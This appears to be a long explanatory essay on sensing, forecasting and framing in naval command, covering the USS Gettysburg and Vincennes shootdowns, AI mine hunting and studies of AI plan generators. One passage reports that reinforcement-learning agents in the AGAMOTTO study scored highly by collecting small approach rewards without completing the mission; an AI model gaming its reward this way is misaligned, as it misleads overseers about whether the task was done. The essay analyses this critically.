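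USS Gettysburg's equipment had been failing for weeks. Business Insider reported that early in the deployment the Navy found "significant degradation" in the system that let the cruiser work with other units, and that the problems extended to tracking, identification and weapons coordination. Link 16 kept dropping out. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes a list of several intermittent IFF (identification friend or foe) faults that watchstanders, the sailors on duty at the consoles, described to investigators. Some IFF information on the display was stale, and some did not match the tracks from CEC, a network through which ships pool their radar data.

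Marine Corps Times reconstructed the night from the Navy's redacted 152-page report, which uses Greenwich time. At about 5 p.m. on December 21 the strike group launched an attack on Yemen. *Gettysburg* had not helped plan it, and its watch team didn't understand when the jets would leave or how they would return. Link 16 was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9. The Houthis struck back sooner than expected, so commanders switched more aircraft to defending the ships. This surprised the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors with concerns.

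The strike group faced real threats, shooting down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to a US official cited in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. There were also reports of more drones in the air.

The watch in *Gettysburg*'s combat information centre was changing as the defending jets returned to the carrier. A helicopter was landing on the cruiser, so the crew had to reduce the main radar's coverage until shortly before the ship fired. An E-2D Hawkeye radar aircraft overhead might have filled the gap, but it was having radar trouble too. The new operators didn't know that the IFF was malfunctioning, according to The Washington Times (2025). Observers on the cruiser also believed every friendly aircraft had already landed. When two F/A-18 Super Hornets appeared as unknown contacts, the team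 took them for cruise missiles.

*Gettysburg* fired one missile at each jet between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. The first crew, who had been refuelling other aircraft, watched the missile climb and turn toward them, and ejected just before it hit. Rescuers later pulled both from the water. The second crew lit their afterburners, waited with a hand on the ejection handle, and felt the jet shake as the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind. AP reported that the ship had stopped this missile shortly before impact, but the aircrew described its motor burning out, so it is unclear whether anyone on the cruiser helped save the second jet. *Gettysburg* also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire.

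At 11:25, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the group had identified a missile, which was the group's first sign of trouble. Then someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire.

#### What failed

The IFF, the data link and the Hawkeye's radar malfunctioned. The cruiser also had to reduce its radar coverage to land the helicopter, which left the crew with less information at a bad time.

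The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), mentions none of this. It blames too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning roughly that sailors did not step in firmly enough when a colleague or superior was going wrong. But the investigators' conclusion, as quoted by The War Zone, cites the deficient IFF and Link 16, so The Aviationist's statement that no mechanical failures contributed is hard to accept. The investigators held the captain responsible partly because he could have understood those faults and allowed for them.

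The investigators called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also found that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. They concluded that the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the accumulated risk.

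The strike group had evidence that these were friendly aircraft, and at least one screen showed it by about the time of the first shot. This matters for judging the machines, because the group had sensed more than the people with the missiles knew. Better radar on *Gettysburg* might have helped, but so might a call from the carrier to say that some of its jets were still in the air.

Arguably the most damaging failure was that the watch team did not know about the IFF fault. The equipment did not make its condition obvious, the people who knew about the fault did not pass it on, and the strike group had left it essentially unaddressed. Investigators also criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*. This over-reliance was unusual because, in the published accounts, no computer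 identified the jets as missiles. The screen showed two unknown contacts, and the crew took them for missiles because that was what they expected to see.

That expectation is a frame, so even this nearly pure sensing problem depended on framing. If everyone believes that all the friendly aircraft have landed, they are unlikely to identify an unknown contact as friendly. Software might have corrected the belief without radar by comparing the aircraft launched with the aircraft landed, but someone would have had to keep the list of aircraft accurate while commanders were changing the jets' tasks.

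The Navy says it has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. Officials told The War Zone that the IFF problem affected other ships as well as cruisers, and that the Navy had begun 15 training initiatives. Neither figure shows how often IFF replies still go astray. According to Breaking Defense, a senior official told reporters he could not say with full confidence that the Navy had addressed everything that could happen.

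Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Marine Corps Times says the Navy relieved him, while The Washington Times says his standard two-year tour had ended. The Navy has not published the penalties it imposed. A German warship made a similar mistake in the same campaign in February 2024, when it targeted an American drone, which survived because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

### Mines: an easier kind of sensing

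AI has a narrower task in mine hunting. In Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations), underwater drones scan the seabed with sonar and cameras, and their software picks out objects that may be mines. Sailors then review the images. The Navy started the project with the Defense Innovation Unit in 2022 because it was concerned that its existing models were inaccurate and slow to adapt, according to Verdict (2024). In 2026 the Navy gave the software company Domino Data Lab a contract worth up to $99.7 million to expand the work, which Reuters linked to the search for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz.

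The published results are mostly about time. Alex Campbell of the Defense Innovation Unit told Bloomberg in 2024 that the project had helped halve the time needed to search the seabed. Missions had become two days shorter and used ten fewer sailors. The Navy had also cut the time needed to get an updated model onto a drone from six months to less than a week. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reported that the Navy first demonstrated this at an exercise in the fall of 2023.

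None of these figures measures the share of mines that the software finds or the number of harmless objects it flags. A search that takes half as long is an improvement only if it misses no more mines than before, and it might miss more in coastal waters. Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a request for research from small businesses, reports that software built for uniform seabeds with little marine life had trouble telling targets from marine life near the coast. The notice doesn't mention AMMO, and quick retraining is meant to deal with this sort of problem.

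Even so, the task suits a machine much better than the one on *Gettysburg*. Most mines stay put, so a drone can go back for another look. Once the Navy knows an object is a mine, it doesn't have to judge intent as well. Divers or vehicles can often find out what an object was, which gives engineers reliable examples for the next version of the model.

False alarms also do far less harm in a mine search. Suppose a drone finds 1,000 objects, of which five are mines, and its software flags 95% of the mines and 5% of everything else (again, invented rates). Of the roughly 55 objects flagged, only about one in eleven will be a mine. That would be disastrous on a warship deciding whether to shoot, but here it means that sailors examine 55 images instead of 1,000. Missing a mine is the serious error, and at these rates there is nearly a one-in-four chance of missing at least one of the five.

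Mine detection is a bounded task, but conditions change. An enemy can lay a new type of mine, and Campbell pointed out that the Red Sea's floor looks different from the one off Hawaii. AMMO's software therefore also monitors how well the detection models perform in the field, so that engineers can find failures and send corrections. Fiddler AI, one of the companies involved, says such monitoring had been difficult.

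### What a machine should report about itself

*Gettysburg*'s crew needed something similar for their IFF within seconds. The Navy's SAILS notice asks for a confidence score on every track, but such a score helps only if it changes when the equipment fails. Software that assumed IFF was working when it scored the two jets would have repeated the crew's mistake with a precise-looking number attached.

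The most useful figure would be the share of known friendly aircraft that had answered recently. A ship can query aircraft whose identity it already knows, such as its own helicopter, and count the replies. If only two in ten answered in the last 15 minutes, another aircraft's failure to reply is very weak evidence that it is hostile. Bayes' rule also requires this figure. A single successful test would not show that the system was reliable, because *Gettysburg*'s faults came and went.

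Where the warning appears also matters. The crew had frequent IFF trouble, and one more fault light on a distant panel might have made no difference. A label beside the contact, such as "unknown, IFF unreliable since 22:50", would reach the person about to use the information. It would also remain after a change of watch, when the crew's own knowledge was lost. The same label could give the age of the last radar report and show whether the track was coasting. Areas the radar could not currently cover should look different from areas it had searched and found empty.

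Such warnings would add clutter to a busy screen, and designers would have to test whether crews read them under pressure. Equipment also can't detect all of its own faults, but comparing systems catches some of the ones it misses. If an aircraft is sending its identity over Link 16 but seems silent on IFF, one of the two systems is probably broken. On *Gettysburg* both were unreliable, so the crew would have had to ask the carrier by radio whether all its jets had landed.

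## Forecasting: predicting moves and proposing plans

Even a perfect track describes only the present. A tactical action officer also needs to know where a contact will be in four minutes, and a fleet staff may need to know what an enemy squadron will do on Thursday if the fleet moves on Wednesday. Both are forecasts, but they require different information and go wrong in different ways.

### Four kinds of forecast

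The simplest forecast extends a contact's path by assuming a steady course and speed, as the formula for the closest point of approach does. If the contact may have turned, an officer can be sure only that it lies inside a circle whose radius is its top speed multiplied by the time since the last sighting. After one hour, a ship capable of 15 knots could be anywhere in about 700 square nautical miles of sea. After four hours, the area is about 11,300. The forecast soon becomes vague, though the ship's top speed limits the error.

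Past behaviour can narrow the area where a ship might be. Ferries keep timetables, tankers follow shipping lanes and patrol boats return to base for fuel, so software trained on months of tracks can pick out the most likely places within that area. This is harder than projecting a ship's course forward in a straight line because it takes a lot of data and because habits change with the season or the start of a war, though fishing crews don't change theirs to fool a navy's software.

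An opponent might change its behavior once it works out what the software predicts, which makes its choices harder to forecast than a habit. Suppose a navy has one ship to stop boats from running a blockade through two channels. The ship catches 90% of the boats that go north if it guards the northern channel, and 60% of those that go south if it guards the wider southern channel. It catches none in the channel it leaves open. In the past, 70% of boats have gone north, so software trained on that record recommends guarding the north every night, and the ship catches 63% of all boats (0.7 × 0.9). Once the crews work out the rule, they all go south and the ship catches none.

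The navy can protect itself by choosing at random which route to guard. Let q be the probability that it guards the north on a given night. A boat going north then has a 0.9q chance of capture, and a boat going south has a 0.6(1 − q) chance. The two are equal when q = 0.4, and the ship then catches 36% of the boats whichever way they go. That is far below 63%, but the crews can't lower it by studying the navy's habits. They could also distort the prediction, for instance by sending empty boats north for a month.

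In *IFPV*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran seven air attack plans in simulation and saw the defence sometimes do worse when it predicted the attackers' movements. The attackers succeeded 71% of the time on average when the defence made no predictions, and 70% when it used a language model trained in the ordinary way to predict their movements. On two of the plans, however, their success rose from 62% to 90% and from 66% to 80% when the defence used the model. Huang and colleagues suspect that decoys misled it. When they retrained the model to pay more attention to the bombers, the attackers' average success fell to 60%. They describe 100 runs per plan, but 53.3%, which appears three times in their results, can't come from 100 runs, so some of these differences may rest on far fewer runs.

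Estimating the results of one's own plan is usually the hardest forecast. It requires predicting how the opponent will react, and the fleet's own ships may break down or arrive late. There is also very little evidence to learn from. If a destroyer sails through a strait without incident, nobody finds out what would have happened had it stayed away.

Planners therefore use simulations, whose results depend on how thoroughly the simulated enemy's options are searched. Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, held one side's plan fixed in 50 invented scenarios, some of them about intercepting ships, and let the other side pick the best of a growing number of random replies. The first side won 92% of the simulated battles when the other side had one reply and 82% when it had eight to choose from. The first side's average advantage score, on which 0.5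 means the two plans are equally good, fell from 0.516 with one reply to 0.479 with sixteen. Much of this decline is to be expected, since the best of sixteen random replies will tend to be better than a single one, and the numbers don't carry over to a real fleet. But when a plan looks strong in simulation, a staff can usefully ask how many enemy replies it was tested against.

### How a plan generator works

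Suppose a fleet staff has orders to get a convoy through a blockaded strait by Friday. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) describes how software might help. The paper is about land warfare, but the steps would be much the same at sea.

A language model first reads the order from higher headquarters and extracts the tasks, the purpose and the limits, such as the Friday deadline. Other models combine sensor reports, maps and knowledge of the enemy's doctrine to show where enemy forces are or probably are. Park and colleagues think this analysis of the mission needs more precision than any later step, because a mistake here is likely to spoil the plans that follow.

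The generator then combines routes, units and timings into candidate plans. Language models can write plans that read well but need more fuel or ammunition than the force has, so Huang and colleagues add a check based on fixed rules. If a plan fails, the software sends the error back to the planning model so it can repair the plan.

The software then runs a simulated wargame, playing each plan many times against an expected enemy plan, with weapon hits determined at random. The design by Park and colleagues uses the most likely enemy plan. This saves time, but a plan that does very well against the most likely enemy move can do terribly against the second most likely.

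The software then scores the plans. Huang and colleagues combine the success rate, the losses and ammunition used, and how far units strayed from their planned paths. A simpler version is

score = probability of success − λ × expected ships lost

where λ sets how much success the commander would give up to save a ship. Say plan A has a 90% chance of getting the convoy through and loses half a ship on average, while plan B has an 80% chance and loses 0.2. With λ at 0.2, A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.76. With λ at 0.5, A scores 0.65 and B scores 0.70. The forecasts are identical and the recommendation has changed. Choosing λ is the same kind of judgment as weighing a wrongful shooting against a missed attack, and a programmer may have made it long before the commander sees the list.

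In the last step, people revise the plans and choose one. The commander might forbid a route or move the tankers to the rear, and the software then reruns the simulation. Park and colleagues want the software to show at which stage of the operation each plan gains or loses, so the staff can find the part to change.

A staff should also check that the software uses the information they enter. Vidra and colleagues gave their generator a setting for how to frame each scenario, and later discovered that the software stored the setting but produced exactly the same plans regardless. They caught the fault because they could inspect the settings, plans and scores separately. On a finished product without that access, an officer could enter the political background and never learn that it had no effect on the plans.

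### From COA-GPT to the systems of 2026

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), from the US Army's research laboratory, showed that a general-purpose language model could draft plans without special training. The researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo, which is now several generations old, a mission, a description of the ground, the position of every unit and extracts from army doctrine, and it produced plans within seconds. They tested the plans in a modified version of the computer game *StarCraft II*, in which a force had to cross a river by its bridges and destroy the defenders.

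After two rounds of human comments, the best version scored on average 3.4% below a human expert. In the second comment, the person told the model which bridge to assign to the scouts and to send most of the other units in two groups at the enemy's artillery, so a good part of the final plan came from a human. The plans also lost more friendly units than the other methods did. Goecks and Waytowich think this was probably because each unit received one order at the start and kept to it, while the expert could redirect units throughout the battle. The enemy followed a script, with most units moving to fixed positions and one flying a fixed patrol, so the test shows little about predicting an opponent's choices.

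Huang and colleagues divided the work among several language-model agents, which explored routes, estimated the results and coordinated the aircraft. Against a defence that made no predictions, their system succeeded in 86% of runs, compared with 72% for a single model that wrote the whole plan at once. It also lost fewer aircraft. In a separate test against the improved defence, which did make predictions, it succeeded 61% of the time, more often than any general-purpose model they tried.

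They also compared the simulation's ranking of seven plans with rankings by human experts and by a language model that judged the plans as text. The experts' ranking matched the simulation's, except that they swapped the top two plans. The language model chose the same top plan as the simulation but ranked the simulation's sixth-place plan fourth. Seven plans are too few to settle which method is best, and the simulation is only a model. The simulation ranked Plan 7 last and recorded it as a failure, but another set of results in the same paper gives a Plan 7 the highest success rate of the seven against the same defence. Unless these are different plans, the paper's scoring needs explaining.

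*AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) connected a combat simulator to a map application that American troops already use, so that a junior leader could rehearse a plan or ask for a new one. Rehearsal worked for a single squad on a set route. To generate plans, the software used reinforcement learning, trying actions and learning from the points they earned. Corbett trained five versions to attack an enemy squad. All finished within the six-hour limit, but none carried out the mission successfully.

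Corbett thinks the software probably settled on fairly good routes and missed better ones that a leader might have planned. The scoring may have contributed. The three highest-scoring versions killed no enemies, yet averaged between 7.75 and 8.66 points, nearly as many as the roughly 9.5 available for destroying the whole enemy squad of about ten soldiers. They presumably earned most of their points from the small rewards for moving closer to the squad. Corbett now proposes starting the search from the leader's own plan, but this approach is untested. It would probably save time, though it might also keep the search close to that plan.

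### The DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), that compared software with people. Companies and one Air Force team built the software in a week or two with help from serving battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from screens much as a ship's watch team does.

In the April experiment, battle managers decided which actions toward an object were possible, permitted and desirable, whether attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. They worked through one scenario unaided and then a similar one with the software. Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that the average decision took a seventh of the time with the software. The software produced three times as many valid solutions and made errors about as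 often as people did. Because the managers always used the software second, practice may account for some of the gain.

In the summer, the task was to choose a weapon for a known target. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reported recommendations in under ten seconds, with accuracy on par with people's. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent a minute on each would need five hours to read the solutions to one problem.

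Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force gave more modest figures in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He said the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes, but not all of the software's plans were workable. He gave the example of a plan that relied on an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud.

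The third experiment, in September, tested software and people on planning whole courses of action, and its figures are now the most quoted. Henley reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software took under a minute and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the same standard.

Colonel John Ohlund, who oversaw the work, gave several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training. One participant had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of unfamiliar material, and people forgot some of it under pressure. The company behind the best tool reformatted all the data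 so its software could read it. Ohlund said no tool was ready for planning staffs to use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps toward a plan that a force can carry out.

The comparison also sets the best of several tools against people in general. The published accounts omit the other tools' results, the number of plans behind the percentages, and whether the assessors knew which plans came from machines. The 97% shows that the plans made sense to assessors, but not that they would beat an opponent.

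Even so, the gap is too large to dismiss. Real staffs also meet unfamiliar problems and forget parts of long briefings, and a maritime operations centre could easily face one of the experiment's problems, protecting a disabled Navy vessel adrift at sea. The experiment is good evidence that well-prepared software can draft sensible plans faster than tired people working outside their speciality, but much weaker evidence about how it would compare with an experienced naval staff working on a familiar problem.

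### The Intelligent Ship trials

The fullest public test on naval officers comes from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). Its Intelligent Ship project joined software agents from different suppliers into one system and had officers use them in a simulated warship. Cooke and Tate (2023), in *Intelligent Ship Phase 2*, describe the agents, which covered far more than forecasting:

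| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Red Mirror | Predicts what the adversary will do next |
| Blue Mirror | Predicts the ship's own behaviour from what an adversary could observe |
| Alternative Futures Planning Officer | Tests plans, compares events with the chosen plan and proposes a new one if it is going wrong |
| SYCOIEA | Assesses which tracks are threats and recommends responses |
| TACNAV | Plans safe routes, including routes that suit the ship's weapons |
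| CIAO | Arbitrates between conflicting advice from other agents |
| KNOT | Turns written naval orders into data for other agents, and the reverse |
| GALILEO | Breaks a mission into tasks and assigns them |
| ACE | Manages power and propulsion |
| IBIS | Ranks repairs after damage and estimates how long they will take |
| IRIS | Displays information from several agents together |

The Alternative Futures Planning Officer mostly predicts from past patterns, using a neural network trained on how objects usually move. Red Mirror is meant to predict an opponent's choice. Its submarine version assumes that the submarine has detected the ship and is passing through, shadowing, attacking or withdrawing, and marks the area where the submarine probably is. If the submarine hasn't detected the ship, the prediction rests on a false assumption. SYCOIEA is closer to the use of weapons. Depending on its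 mode, the operator either has to accept its recommendations or has a chance to veto them, which roughly corresponds to levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

Dstl held four evaluation events, the last shortly before the phase ended in March 2022. In the scenario, the English Channel represented a strait under blockade, and the ship was sent ahead of a carrier group to gather information. A small group of Dstl's military advisers played the commanding officer, the air-warfare officer, the principal warfare officer (who directs the fighting in a British operations room), the officer of the watch and the marine engineering officer. In the final event they completed five runs, which covered planning the entry, moving through the area while an adversary probed the ship, air defence and damage control. In some runs officers carried information between the agents, and in others the agents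 exchanged it directly over a network. After each part, the officers filled in questionnaires on workload, situation awareness and trust.

In *The UK's Intelligent Ship project*, Tate, Purvis and colleagues found that networking the agents appeared to make officers feel less rushed and may also have reduced their mental effort, mainly in air defence and damage control. During planning, transit and probing, however, the officers' situation awareness and willingness to trust automation appeared to fall. One possible reason for the loss of awareness is that officers who hand over planning don't learn what they would have learned by doing it themselves.

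The order of the runs could also explain some of this, but accounts of the order conflict. Cooke and Tate put the stand-alone runs first in one passage and the networked runs first in another, while Tate and colleagues put the networked runs first. If the networked runs did come first, practice could explain why officers had better awareness in the stand-alone runs. It couldn't explain why those runs felt more rushed, since practice should have made them feel calmer. If the stand-alone runs came first, practice could instead explain why the networked runs felt less rushed, and the fall in awareness would be harder to explain.

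Both accounts present the results as only indicative. There were few officers, they never swapped roles, and they had little time to learn the agents. Some agents also had much cruder displays than others. Five runs can't separate the effect of the network from these factors. The results do make it worth testing on real crews whether automation that helps in a fast air battle weakens a commander's understanding in the slower work beforehand.

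The officers generally spoke to each other less when the agents shared information. This may be efficient, but people also learn about faults by talking, and the watch on *Gettysburg* badly needed that information. In earlier Intelligent Ship events, officers had used voice calls to check that the software was doing what they had asked. The developers responded by building a status display, but couldn't run it in the final event because the servers lacked the capacity.

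Blue Mirror produced the trial's clearest forecasting result. It predicted the course changes that the ship's software would recommend with 50% accuracy to within a 10-degree sector and 90% to within a 40-degree sector. This was more accurate than simple rules, such as assuming that the ship would do whatever it had done most often. Some of this predictability is harmless, because the navigation agent followed the international rules for avoiding collisions, and other ships should be able to predict that. In a fight, though, an enemy with similar software could wait where the ship was about to go. A navy that buys a planner should test how well an outsider can predict its recommendations.

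Tate and Cooke's *Human Autonomy Teaming in Naval C2* describes how, in phase 3, the project designed an air-defence team from the beginning instead of fitting agents to existing jobs. Much of the work concerned arbitration between conflicting plans. For example, TACNAV might propose turning the ship away from traffic while the weapons software needs it to hold a heading so that a weapon can reach its target, and the engines may not have the power for either. Tate and Cooke propose arbitrators at several levels, some using fixed rules and others machine learning, with one at the top to manage the rest. They also note that officers' trust and awareness suffered when the officers couldn't tell whether an agent had no plan or was still calculating.

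Tate and Cooke report no operator scores for the new team and say that the project's experiments had not used realistic data. Phase 3 is therefore useful as a design for later trials, but it neither confirms nor overturns the phase 2 results.

### Keeping score

None of these tests shows whether a naval staff should believe software that puts the chance of an event at 70%. For that, the staff needs to know whether the software is calibrated, meaning that the events to which it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A common overall measure is the Brier score:

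Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

Imagine three programs that forecast each evening whether a rival destroyer will leave port the next day. Over ten days it sails three times.

| Program | Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% every day | 0.210 |
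| B | 80% on four days, on three of which it sails; 10% on six days, when it stays | 0.082 |
| C | 99% on five days, on three of which it sails; 1% on five days, when it stays | 0.196 |

Program A is perfectly calibrated but almost useless, because its forecasts never show the staff which day to watch. B is much better. C's forecasts also contain some information about when the destroyer sails, but overconfidence cancels nearly all of its value. If C had forecast 60% instead of 99%, its score would have been 0.12. The difference could matter a great deal in the operations room, where a captain who fires only when the probability of attack exceeds 75% would fire on a forecast of 99% but not on a calibrated 60%.

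Ten days is far too short a record to judge calibration. If a program is calibrated at 70%, then out of 20 such forecasts, from 10 to 18 could easily come true. With 200 forecasts, the likely range narrows to about 127 to 153. A staff that forecasts ship movements every day can collect that many within a year or so. It will probably never record 200 surprise attacks, and a good average score can hide complete failure on rare events. If a program gives a 0% chance of attack every day for 1,000 days and an attack comes on one of them, its Brier score is 0.001, where 0 is perfect.

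Before relying on the software's forecasts, a staff would need a log of them, recorded before the outcomes are known. Each entry should state the exact event and deadline, the probability, the software version and the data it had. It should also include a forecast from a simple rule and one from an officer who hasn't seen the software's forecast, since a program that beats neither adds little. The staff should score rare and dangerous events separately, and compare recent months with earlier ones in case the adversary has learned to fool the software. They should also start a new record for each new version of the software.

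The staff should also log what they did about each forecast. If the software predicts an ambush, the convoy changes route and no ambush follows, the forecast may have been wrong, or the new route may have avoided the ambush. Staff can rarely score a forecast about a plan they rejected, because they never see how that plan would have turned out. They can score parts of the plan they chose, such as arrival times, fuel use and which enemy ships responded. The SAILS notice calls for recommendations that take account of the model's past performance, and this kind of log would provide a record of it. Dstl's papers give no such record for Red Mirror, and the DASH accounts give none for the Air Force's tools.

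### The option nobody generated

A decision aid's scores cover only the options on its list. COA-GPT could command a unit to advance and fight whatever it met or to attack a particular enemy, but not to wait or withdraw. In the second DASH experiment, the question was which weapon to use, so leaving the target alone wasn't an option.

A long list can make such a gap harder to notice, because ten plans look like a thorough search even if they are all versions of the same idea. Vidra and colleagues generated eight plans at a time and dropped any plan that another one matched or beat on every measure. On average, only about two of the eight remained.

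People leave options out too. The human team in Claude's account came up with three plans, and software that searches widely may well find a good one that a tired staff would miss. Staff and software are likely to miss different options, so it makes sense for officers to write down their own before they see the software's. They can also require every list to include waiting and withdrawing, and have the software record each plan it rejected and the rule that excluded it.

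These measures help only if the goal is right. A plan generator set to get the convoy through the strait by Friday will discard any plan that holds the ships outside for two more days while diplomats negotiate. The staff would discover that option only by asking whether the convoy has to be through by Friday.

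## Framing: deciding what an adversary's move means

A staff that asks whether its convoy really has to be through the strait by Friday has moved from comparing plans to questioning its own picture of the situation. Gary Klein, a psychologist known for studying how fire commanders decide under pressure, worked with several colleagues in the 2000s to develop the data/frame account of this kind of thinking. It describes how people arrive at a frame and how facts can later overturn it.

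### How a frame works

Klein uses "frame" to mean whatever ties a set of facts together and explains them, such as a story, a map or a plan. People settle on a frame early, often from three or four striking facts, and it then guides what they look for and what they dismiss as noise. If two officers disagree about whether jamming or a broken antenna cut the satellite link, they will look for different evidence and soon be working from different facts.

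Facts also affect the frame. Eventually one doesn't fit, and the officer has to explain it away, consider a second frame alongside the first, or abandon the first. Explaining it away is often right, because sensors produce strange readings every day and a watch team that abandoned its view at each one would never act. But explaining away an accurate reading can feel just as sensible as explaining away a faulty one.

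### An exercise or a blockade

Suppose twelve warships leave a rival's naval base on a Monday and form a line across the approaches to a neighbour's main port. The rival government has announced five days of gunnery practice and told merchant ships to keep clear. The fleet staff's software correctly identifies every warship and correctly forecasts that they will hold the line until Saturday.

These movements fit both an annual exercise and the first five days of a blockade that the government is calling an exercise so that nobody reacts until the ships are in place. Better tracking won't distinguish the two, because seeing movements that both explanations predict doesn't change the odds. A staff that gave a blockade a 5% chance on Monday should still give it 5% on Thursday, even after a hundred satellite passes and a perfect forecast of the ships' movements.

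A different kind of fact would distinguish a blockade from an exercise, but the staff will look for it only if they have thought of a blockade. Suppose that in a blockade there is a 60% chance that the warships turn back a merchant ship outside the firing area by Wednesday, and in an exercise a 1% chance. One such report would multiply the odds of a blockade by 60, raising its probability from 5% to 76%. A staff that believes it is watching an exercise will focus on the gunnery. To test for a blockade, it would need to listen to the radio calls to grain ships and find out whether the supply vessels have brought food for a week or for two months.

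The rival's intent is a separate matter. Its government may want to close the port, or only to frighten the neighbour. It may also be undecided and waiting to see whether anyone objects. In that case there is no settled intent to discover, however good the intelligence, but the fleet staff still has to decide what kind of situation it is in and what to do next.

### USS Vincennes, July 3, 1988

The American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The fullest evidence is in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), for which Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the crew's testimony with tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system.

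In 1987, American warships began escorting Kuwaiti tankers through the Persian Gulf, where Iran and Iraq were attacking shipping. That May, an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the frigate *Stark*, whose captain had judged the aircraft harmless. Revised rules of engagement then made clear that commanders did not have to wait for someone to shoot at them.

By July 1988 American crews were expecting trouble because Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used, and intelligence reports warned of an attack over the July 4 weekend. The reports also linked Iranian F-14s with the IFF reply Mode II code 1100. Mode II is a military setting, whereas any aircraft can reply in Mode III, which air traffic controllers use.

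On the morning of July 3, the cruiser's helicopter reported that Iranian gunboats had fired at it. Captain Will Rogers chased the boats into Iranian waters. The admiral who gave him permission to open fire did not know where the ship was, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*. The gun battle began at 06:43 Greenwich time. When one of the cruiser's two main guns jammed, the ship turned sharply to aim the other, and books and loose equipment fell from desks and consoles in the combat information centre.

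Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas at 06:47, 27 minutes late. The cruiser's radar detected it over the runway, 47 miles away. An operator entered it as "unknown, assumed enemy", as standing orders required for aircraft coming from Iran. At about 06:50 the identification supervisor saw a Mode II 1100 reply on his indicator and announced a possible F-14. Another operator tagged the track "F-14" on the large screen, and a minute later the ship was warning an "Iranian fighter" by radio.

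*Vincennes* told the task force commander that it would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. The commander agreed on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first, but he had no usable data link to check the ship's report. Around the same time, an officer who had seen the track climbing called out that it might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgment. He held his fire at 20 miles because nobody had picked up a fighter's radar. Then he heard that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. He turned the firing key at 06:54:05, and two missiles hit the airliner 38 seconds later. Rogers had known of the possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds before deciding.

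#### What Aegis recorded

| | On the tapes | In the crew's reports and recollections |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | Mode III code 6760 throughout | Mode II code 1100, seen briefly |
| Altitude | A steady climb to 13,500 feet | A descent in the last 15 miles |
| Speed | About 380 knots near the end | 445 to 450 knots |
| Course | Inside the airway, about three miles off its centre line | Off the centre line and turning to attack |

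Contrary to some accounts of the shootdown, Aegis did not identify the aircraft as civilian. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the Department of Defense investigation that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. That was still a matter for human judgment. The cruiser's radar operators could not even tell a large aircraft from a small one. People, rather than Aegis, entered both the "assumed enemy" and "F-14" labels.

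The Aegis data on the aircraft's climb, speed and flight along an airway all fitted an airliner. Crowe was right, though, that no sensor reading clearly ruled out an F-14, since a fighter pilot can fly along an airway and send a Mode III code. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

The Mode II reply probably came from a different aircraft. The supervisor had selected the airliner's track, but for almost 90 seconds the indicator kept querying the area over Bandar Abbas where he had first pointed it. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground there could have answered. If so, the equipment detected a real reply and the supervisor attached it to the wrong track.

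#### How the frame held

The frame was in place before the airliner took off. Standing orders classified every track from Iran as "assumed enemy", and the holiday warnings and the gun battle suggested what the enemy might be doing. General George Crist, then head of US Central Command, later ordered a correction to that rule.

Fogarty listed 16 considerations behind the decision to fire. Several were background, such as the *Stark*. Others were true of the aircraft but fitted an airliner too. It had come from a shared airfield, it was heading toward the ship, and it was not answering. (The pilots were probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to listen to the distress frequency.)

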